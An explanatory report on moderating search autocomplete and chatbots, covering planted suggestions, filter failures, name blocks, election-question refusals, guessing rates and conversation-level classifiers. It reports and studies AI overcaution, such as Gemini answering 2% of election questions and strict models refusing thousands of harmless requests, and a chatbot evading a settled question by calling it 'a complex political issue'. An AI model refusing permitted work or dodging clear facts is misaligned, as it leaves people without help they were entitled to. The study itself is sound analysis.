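Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad material doesn't fix a data void, because more will appear unless somebody publishes reliable material. This objection applies more strongly to removing search results than to removing suggestions. Someone who searches for a town expects to find pages about it, but a search engine can leave the list of suggestions empty for a few hours until reliable reports appear.

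Hazen and colleagues used Google Trends to compare neutral and derogatory searches about a US politician and a television commentator, and found that derogatory searches often overtook neutral ones after bad news. An engine that ranks suggestions by recent popularity may then show the insults until the surge is no longer recent. The researchers could not tell whether such surges come from organised campaigns or from many people getting angry at once, but the cause makes little difference to a moderator. They recommend checking the suggestions for any name whose search volume suddenly changes.

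### Misspellings

People can get an insult past a filter by misspelling it, splitting it into pieces or abbreviating it. Bing's log contained "(person) is an eediot" and "(person) is a pos", where "pos" stands for an obscene insult. Adding "pos" to a block list would also suppress suggestions about point-of-sale systems (shop tills). A grammar that blocks "pos" only after "(person) is a" would avoid most of those mistakes, but somebody has to notice the abbreviation first.

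Correcting spelling before filtering helps with simple cases, but Hazen and colleagues note that manipulators have found increasingly sophisticated ways around automatic correction. Misspelled prefixes are also easier to manipulate because fewer people type them. An unusual misspelling of a popular search is in effect a small data void, where a planted query has less competition.

### Planted suggestions

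Some businesses pay for a place in the suggestions. In May 2017, someone who typed "online backup free download" into Google could see a suggestion for Strongvault, a program that installed unwanted advertising software. In *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues built a system to find such cases without access to the search companies' logs.

The system first compares the meaning of the prefix and the suggestion. A planted suggestion tends to add an obscure, specific name, while a genuine one more often adds a general word such as "reviews". This step reduced 114 million pairs to about one million. The system then runs the remaining queries and checks the results. For one backup query, Google was suggesting Strongvault as a popular search, but the name did not appear in the top 100 results for the original query. Norton, a well-known brand, appeared often in the top 20.

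Wang and colleagues concluded that 0.48% of Google's suggestions in their sample were planted, compared with 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. Nearly 2% of the 14 million prefixes they examined had at least one planted suggestion. On Google, planted suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for genuine ones.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers could rarely prove that somebody had planted a suggestion. They relied on signs such as an unpopular product appearing where a popular one would be expected. When they checked 1,000 pairs by hand, they agreed with their system about 95% of the time, but they looked for much the same signs as the system did, so both might mistake an obscure product with a few enthusiastic customers for a planted one. The researchers started from search terms that advertisers pay a lot for and added terms about gambling and medicines,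 so planted suggestions are probably rarer in everyday searches.

There is better evidence that planting suggestions works. The researchers paid a company to promote a phrase of their own, and within a month it was Google's top suggestion. The company had hired people around the United States to search for the phrase, click on the researchers' website and then click on a link there. A filter for automated searches would have trouble detecting this, because real people were typing from many places.

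Checking the linked pages would catch Quill's "zipload" entry but not most planted suggestions. Only 5.6% of the planted suggestions that Wang and colleagues detected led to hacked or malicious sites in the top 20 results. The rest included many ordinary products and services that were listed higher than their popularity justified.

People also manipulate suggestions to hide criticism. Kayser-Bril reports that some companies pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to push an unflattering suggestion down the list by searching for chosen terms. A filter for harmful wording can't detect this, because every query may be inoffensive.

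### Song titles and place names

Many false suppressions happen because the filter lacks information about what a phrase refers to. "Judd apatow [sick in the head]" looks like an insult but names a book by the film-maker Judd Apatow. "Prince william [trash]" also looks like an insult but is a search for a refuse service in Virginia. Hazen and colleagues suggest comparing a query with a database of titles, businesses and places before suppressing it. A search company can still use a block list for titles that contain obscenities.

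This protects famous subjects better than obscure ones. Apatow's book is in any large database, but Quill's may not be, and the pond project almost certainly isn't. Search sessions, which Pinterest used, could help with local subjects if enough people have searched for them. Banning a common word can block many harmless searches. Pinterest recorded about 13 million harmless searches containing "pot" and 49,000 about the drug, so banning the word would have blocked more than 250 harmless searches for each one about the drug.

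### Why does the list become too flattering?

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave a list of suggestions that looks like an advertisement. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising politician, comparing the top six suggestions before and after filtering.

| Before: "(person) is …" | After: "(person) is …" |
|---|---|
| a liar | back |
| a joke | right |
| evil | awesome |
| a moron | king |
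| wrong | great |
| dumb | from where |

Searches beginning with "(person) is" are mostly insults or praise when the person is polarising, and relatively few are neutral. Suppose 60 of every 100 such searches are hostile, 30 are admiring and 10 are neutral. Once the filter removes the hostile ones, 75% of the rest are admiring. The result looks like support for the person, even though the company applied the same rule to every query.

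Removing the praise as well, as the researchers propose, would leave little on this list besides "[back]" and "[from where]". A short list is worth accepting to avoid the appearance of bias. But the proposal depends on recognising tone. It would remove "[is great]" from Quill's suggestions and keep the rumour "[flood fund yacht]", because the rumour contains no hostile word.

### Suggestions without a query log

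Most of these failures begin with the query log, which anyone can add to by searching. Hiemstra proposes taking suggestions from the clickable text of links instead, which would avoid these failures. Somebody has to publish a link before its text can become a suggestion, and Hiemstra kept only text that occurred at least 15 times.

His test used 952 queries from AOL users whose searches were not in the log that supplied the suggestions. Suggestions from the log scored higher, meaning that the query the person wanted appeared nearer the top, when people had typed only a few letters. Suggestions from link text scored higher after several words.

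| Typed so far | From the query log | From link text |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Three letters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| Five letters | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| Three words | 0.365 | 0.440 |

If autocomplete drew its suggestions from link text, people would have to type about one more character, within the first few letters of a search, to get equally good suggestions. This small amount of extra typing per search becomes large across billions of searches.

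The comparison probably makes link text look better than it is. The log covered a little over two months of one search engine's traffic, whereas the links came from about half a billion web pages. A company such as Google has far more searches to draw on. Links also take longer to reflect new events, so suggestions based on them could miss a plane crash or a new song for days. People can also manipulate these suggestions by publishing many links with the same words, although this takes more effort than typing a search.

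Hiemstra did not measure whether link text produces fewer harmful suggestions, though that is the main reason for using it. Web pages contain stereotypes and rumours too. If 15 blogs linked to a story with the words "Mara Quill flood fund yacht", the rumour would qualify as a suggestion.

A company could take suggestions from the search log for short, popular prefixes and from link text for longer ones. The log is most useful for short, popular prefixes, where manipulation would take an enormous number of searches. Link text did best on longer prefixes, which are easier to manipulate because fewer people type them. Combining the two would keep most of the convenience and remove some of the easiest targets, but nobody has tested the combination for safety.

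### Why fix every name when one person complains?

If Quill reports "mara quill [is an eediot]", the company's quickest response is to block that exact query. But the same insult may also be suggested for her opponent, Tom Barrow, without his knowing. The company would then show the insult after his name and hide it after hers.

Removing only the suggestions that people report can create political bias even if the moderators are fair. Suppose equally many people insult Quill and Barrow, but 80% of the search engine's users support Quill. Her supporters will report more of the insults about her, so the company will protect her better. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend blocking the reported query immediately and then updating the filter to suppress the same form of insult no matter whom it targets. In this case, a moderator would add "eediot" to the grammar's list of insults.

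Google removed the suggestion "are jews [evil]" in 2016. Hiemstra cites an analysis by the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, which found that people asked about 10% fewer such questions in the 12 months after the removal than in the 12 months before. Interest may have been falling anyway, but the drop is consistent with the suggestion having prompted some of the searches. Two years later, Google still showed many similar suggestions about other subjects.

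Accusations of fact need more care than insults. The company can reasonably suppress "(person) is an eediot" for everyone, but a rule against "(person) stole flood money" would also hide that suggestion for an official convicted of doing so. After a complaint about one person, the company can look for the same accusation alongside other names, but it has to check the facts about each person separately.

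## Which blocking methods work for language models?

Blocking "mara quill [is scum]" in a search engine removes that suggestion for good. A chatbot can work the same insult into any number of sentences, so methods that depend on exact wording have carried over badly from search. Refusing a whole topic prevents good answers as well as bad ones. The most promising results come from software that reads the whole conversation, though developers have mainly tested it on a narrow range of subjects.

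### Lists of words and names

In 2018 Google launched Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that finishes people's sentences. According to Reuters' *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (2018), a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and the program suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The stereotype came from pairing the investor with "him", and neither sentence is a problem alone. Google's engineers tried several ways to correct the bias, found none of them reliable, and banned gendered pronouns from the suggestions.

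The ban on gendered pronouns suited Smart Compose because English has only a few of them, the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the program had something to suggest, and a writer who wanted "him" could type three letters. However, it would not stop the program from suggesting "Mr" before an engineer's surname. A chatbot could hardly use the same rule, because it would have to summarize a novel such as *Emma* without writing "she" or "her".

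OpenAI used a harder block on some people's names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribery. It had also falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon restored that name.

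The block stopped ChatGPT from putting the accusation next to Hood's name, but a student who asked about Turley's legal arguments also got an error message. The block affected people who shared a blocked name too. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have had ChatGPT sort the class list. If 200 people share a name and ChatGPT has defamed one of them, the block protects that person but also stops ChatGPT from naming the other 199, who gain nothing from it. The block also covers only the name, so a false story about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", the area Hood represented, would have identified him just as well.

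### Does a patch survive a reworded question?

*Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, January 2026) reports that Google withdrew some AI Overviews after a Guardian investigation found that those about liver tests could lead people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. These Overviews gave numerical ranges without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality (Storyboard18, *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, 2026). This is contextual harm, since the same number can be reassuring for one reader and a warning for another.

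Google removed AI Overviews for two searches that asked, without abbreviations, what the normal range is for liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed two days after the Guardian's report that neither search produced an Overview. But the Guardian still got one when it searched for "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Android Authority pointed out that Google had removed Overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole.

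These tests show that the fix had the same weakness as a block list of whole queries. The fix may also have missed the people who most needed it, because a patient with a test report is quite likely to copy the abbreviation from it. The tests do not prove that the faulty ranges were still appearing, since an Overview for a reworded search might not repeat the original mistake.

Google told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that the company acts when a summary lacks context or breaks its policies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a bad answer disappeared because the system improved or because someone added a phrase to a blocklist.

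A company can easily fool itself in the same way. Suppose that after a patch, one in five rewordings of a question still produces the bad answer. If the company tries four random rewordings, all four will look fine 41% of the time. If it tries 20, that chance falls to about 1%.

One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model will answer correctly next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant and every repeated try.

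The researchers deliberately wrote questions that at least one model failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so models may well be more consistent on written questions about health. But all 18 models scored lower when they had to be consistent than on their best attempts, by 8 to 80 percentage points. A patch therefore needs testing on many wordings, several times each.

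### Refusing a whole topic

A chatbot that declines to discuss a subject is the closest equivalent to autocomplete showing no suggestions. Some companies tried this for the 2024 elections. For a chapter of *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025), Stanusch and colleagues questioned three chatbots about the European Parliament and US presidential elections. Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the questions. ChatGPT answered most of them, but sometimes wrongly. For example, it said that no EU country makes voting compulsory.

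Microsoft's Copilot fell in between. It appeared to have a separate layer of software, added in May 2024, that stopped the model's answer and referred the user to Bing. The researchers asked it 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the EU elections but 23% of the Greek ones. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. Google's moderation of search suggestions is similarly biased towards English.

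When Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the EU questions three months later, they discovered by chance that the blocking rate for English had fallen from 90% to 30%. They prefer strict and consistent blocking on elections unless a company has another safeguard that works.

That was a reasonable position in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that testers that year, including election officials, rated about half of the answers from five models inaccurate. By 2026 chatbots were answering most questions about voting, and several groups measured how well they did.

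Gardner (2026) reported on seven AI products in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six models in ten states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed. The States United Democracy Center tracked ChatGPT and Google's AI over several months. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers Forum AI's study of four chatbots.

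| Study | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Forum AI, reported in May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| States United Democracy Center, winter 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0%, down from 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) the previous fall |

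The studies used different questions and models, so we can't tell from them which rate is typical. The zero also makes the answers look better than they were, because ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the States United questions about governors' races, and a list can be incomplete without containing a false statement.

At the rates Gardner reports, about 139 of every 1,000 answers about voting would contain a wrong or outdated fact, and 59 could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If the chatbot refused as often as Gemini did in 2024, 980 of every 1,000 people who asked would get no answer. A refusal with a link to the state's election office delays a voter by a minute or two, while a bare refusal may leave someone without the deadline they need.

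The case for refusing also depends on the product. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic, which develops Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

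Results from de la Fuente and colleagues suggest that a company that refused only the questions models most often get wrong would leave most errors in place. Of the 150 questions about voting rules, the four worst each drew seven to nine outdated or inaccurate answers out of 12, but together they accounted for only about a tenth of all such errors.

By October 2026, Spanish speakers were getting fewer answers to voting questions than English speakers, the reverse of what happened with Copilot's block. In the study for Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Some of these were presumably technical failures.

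### How often do models guess?

A search engine can simply suggest nothing about a topic with little reliable material. A chatbot in the same position has to say that it doesn't know, and models differ enormously in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on a set of difficult factual questions:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

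The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the remaining 400, so it makes 236 false statements and admits ignorance 164 times. The second guesses on 4%, so it makes 16 false statements and admits ignorance 384 times. Only the second model is safe to ask about an obscure person or a little-known medicine. The guessing rate alone doesn't show how many false statements a model makes, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess.

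The test measures what models can recall, but many chatbots search the web before they answer. Searching seems to help, since only a third of the answers that cited no sources in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues were complete. But search can also return a lot of outdated material. Arizona had changed the time voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot from five business days after the election to five calendar days, and every model except Gemini gave the old rule in at least some of its answers. For the election of 3 November 2026, a voter who relied on the old rule could have missed the deadline by two days.

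A model that readily responds "I don't know" might still have made this mistake, because the answer it found looked well supported. The researchers cite a shortage of current material that is easy to find. Election officials could help by deleting old pages, and developers could have models warn people when a rule has changed recently or varies by state.

False claims are also harder to correct when nobody has published a correction. The six models did well on specific, well-covered allegations of past election fraud, but less well on vaguer ones. Only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's mail ballots, in North Carolina. Some hedging may have been justified, since the state threw out the result of a 2018 congressional race over illegal ballot collection. A chatbot asked about the invented rumour of Mara Quill's yacht would have even less information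 to use, because no journalist may have looked into it.

### Changing the setting but not the request

Researchers can test whether a safety check accounts for context by keeping a request the same and changing its setting. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) does this by pairing questionable requests with descriptions of settings that make them safe or unsafe. For example, a question about the fatal dose of a painkiller is routine in software for training hospital pharmacists but alarming in a homework app for teenagers. The setting strongly affected which requests people judged safe. The models' judgments often differed from people's, and commercial models in particular refused requests that people considered safe in the given setting.

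A search engine has to decide whether to suggest "why do teens [commit suicide]" based almost entirely on the prefix. But a company that builds a chatbot into pharmacy software knows who its users are and can tell the model. What users say about themselves is less reliable, because the model usually can't check it.

Changing one word in a question can show whether a filter responds to risk or to vocabulary. Stanusch and colleagues put different keywords into the same ten election questions and found that Copilot blocked 91% of the versions about the United States but 71.8% of those about the EU. In Dutch, the rates were 74% and 39%. A Dutch question seems no more dangerous when it concerns an American election, so the filter had probably learned or been given more American terms.

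How a subject comes up can matter too. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained that the signature was enough. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only four explained the alternative. A company that tested its chatbot with only the direct question would have concluded that it handled the rule well, but voters who don't know about the rule are likely to ask the broader questions.

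### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Language models can make the same mistake as an autocomplete filter that removes "what is pond [scum]" because of the last word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama-2 refused 38% of them outright. The test also includes 200 requests that models should refuse, so a model can't score well by answering everything.

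Cui and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 harmless requests that models might wrongly refuse. They found that models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. Much of the strictest models' apparent safety therefore came from general caution rather than from telling the two kinds of request apart.

General caution blocks many harmless requests because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. A strict model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 40% of the others stops 95 harmful requests and 3,960 harmless ones. A more discriminating model that refuses 85% of the harmful requests and 5% of the others stops 85 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. The strict model prevents ten more harmful answers but refuses 3,465 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the ten answers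 could help someone build a weapon, but not if they were merely rude.

The people turned away can try rewording the request, but they have to guess which word caused the trouble.

### Reading the whole conversation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Mara Quill's office closes, later which park she runs in, and later still which paths there have no lighting. Together the questions suggest that somebody may be planning to follow her, but a filter that checks only the latest message will pass all three, because each could come from a constituent, a fellow runner or a worried parent.

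Checking every combination of sentences separately soon becomes impossible. A 40-sentence answer contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, while a 200-sentence conversation contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Those counts are for a single text. If each sentence in a ten-sentence text could be any of 1,000 options, there would be 10³⁰ possible texts, whereas a search engine with 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 endings has a million possible pairs.

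A classifier built on a language model can check the combinations without going through them one by one, because it relates each token to all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million such pairs, and the classifier processes them at each stage. It can therefore detect that the question about lighting follows the question about running. Whether it treats the combination as a warning depends on its training. If people labelled the training messages one at a time, the classifier will have learned to approve each question from Quill's stalker, just as a search filter does when annotators never see the prefix.

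Anthropic's classifiers moved from checking questions and answers separately to checking them together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for what the user wrote and another for the model's answer. The second could stop an answer partway through. In a trial on real traffic, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But a classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question, as with an answer such as "Yes, the second one".

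In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues replaced this with a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lighter check screens everything first and passes on only the suspicious cases. The final system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run their original conversation classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

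The newer classifiers refuse 500 requests per million, against roughly 3,800 extra refusals for the earlier system. Most of the 500 could still be mistakes. If only ten requests in a million were truly dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be wrong, but that would affect very few of the chatbot's users. Anthropic measured this itself, and these classifiers look mainly for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, a subject on which developers can write fairly clear rules. A classifier for defamation would also have to determine whether the accusation was true, and one for stereotypes would have to handle disagreement among annotators. People trying to evade these checks will sometimes succeed, so a low error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show how well a method resists them.

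A company also has to compare answers across users to find patterns that span many conversations. For example, reading one whole conversation can't reveal a pattern of advising autistic users to skip parties.

### What can a chatbot do instead of blocking?

A search engine can show or withhold a suggestion. A chatbot can also ask what the user means, limit what it says, or point out a mistake in the question.

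When a patient asks about a liver test result, a chatbot could ask for their age and sex before interpreting it, or tell them to use the range that the laboratory printed next to it. Either would be better than giving a number without context or giving no answer. But people come for answers and may not want to reveal more about their health, and they would soon stop using a chatbot that asked several questions before answering a simple request. It makes most sense to ask when the user's reply would change the advice and a mistake could do serious harm.

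A chatbot can also give part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training GPT-5 to consider whether its answer would be safe, instead of only whether the request sounded harmful. The model can then explain a risky subject in general terms and leave out the details that would let someone cause damage. GPT-5 was more helpful than an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. Partial answers suit requests with both innocent and harmful uses, which search companies can only allow or suppress.

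The best evidence so far is for models' ability to correct false assumptions. de la Fuente and colleagues asked models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. By contrast, Proof News reports that in 2024 Claude had called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld the result. An answer like that avoids saying anything false but doesn't inform the user.

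NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments, and presented them uncritically less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results, though they still rejected the false stories more often than not. People who search see these summaries whether or not they wanted to consult an AI system.

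Both studies mostly used single questions about claims that journalists had already investigated. A model that rejects a false claim at first may stop rejecting it if the user keeps insisting on it over a long conversation, so de la Fuente and colleagues call their own results a best case.
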